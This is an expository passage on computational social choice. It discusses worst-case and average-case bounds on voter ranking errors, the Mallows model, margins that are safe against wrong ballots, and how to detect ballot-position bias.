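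Another approach limits only the total size of the errors and assumes nothing about how they are related. It works most naturally when there is one correct ranking. Suppose ten candidates have a correct order, and the ballots on average put at most 1.5 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, which is about what a Mallows model with φ = 0.15 gives. Let R be any ranking that also differs from the ballots on at most 1.5 pairs on average. For each ballot, the number of pairs R has wrong is at most the number on which R and the ballot differ plus the number the ballot has wrong. Averaging over the ballots, R has at most 3 of the 45 pairs wrong.

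A worst-case guarantee holds even if all the voters make the same mistake, but it is no better with eleven million ballots than with eleven. If voters' errors are independent, eleven ballots are almost always enough to recover the whole order of ten candidates.

In *Making Right Decisions Based on Wrong Opinions*, Gerdus Benadè, Anson Kahng and Ariel Procaccia (2017) look for a less cautious version. They consider all the rankings that could be the truth, given the ballots and the limit on the ballots' average error. They then choose the answer with the smallest average distance from these possible truths, whereas a purely worst-case method minimizes the greatest possible distance.

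When voters have their own preferences, the corresponding limit is on the number of wrong ballots. In a two-candidate election, a lead of 400 votes is safe against errors on fewer than 200 ballots, but 201 errors in favour of the trailing candidate would overturn it. Hardly any close election is secure by this standard, since a 13% error rate implies 1,300 wrong ballots out of 10,000. The standard is too pessimistic for errors caused by distraction and haste, which are unlikely to push everybody the same way, but about right for errors caused by a misleading ballot paper.

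A third approach starts from real ballots. Flanigan and colleagues mention research on how often voting rules violate axioms in simulated and real elections, including a 2014 study of three-candidate contests by Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman. Researchers can use a model fitted to real ballots to estimate how often cycles, ties and other problems arise among profiles like those voters actually produce, without having to imagine the worst electorate or separate preference from error.

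Fitting a model to ballots that share a bias reproduces the bias without revealing it. Where officials rotate the order of names across precincts, a researcher could add a term for the advantage of each ballot position to a random utility model and estimate it from the differences between precincts. That would separate the effect of name order from the voters' preferences. The researcher could not do the same for a bias that affects every ballot equally, such as one caused by the wording of a referendum question, because there would be no differences to compare.
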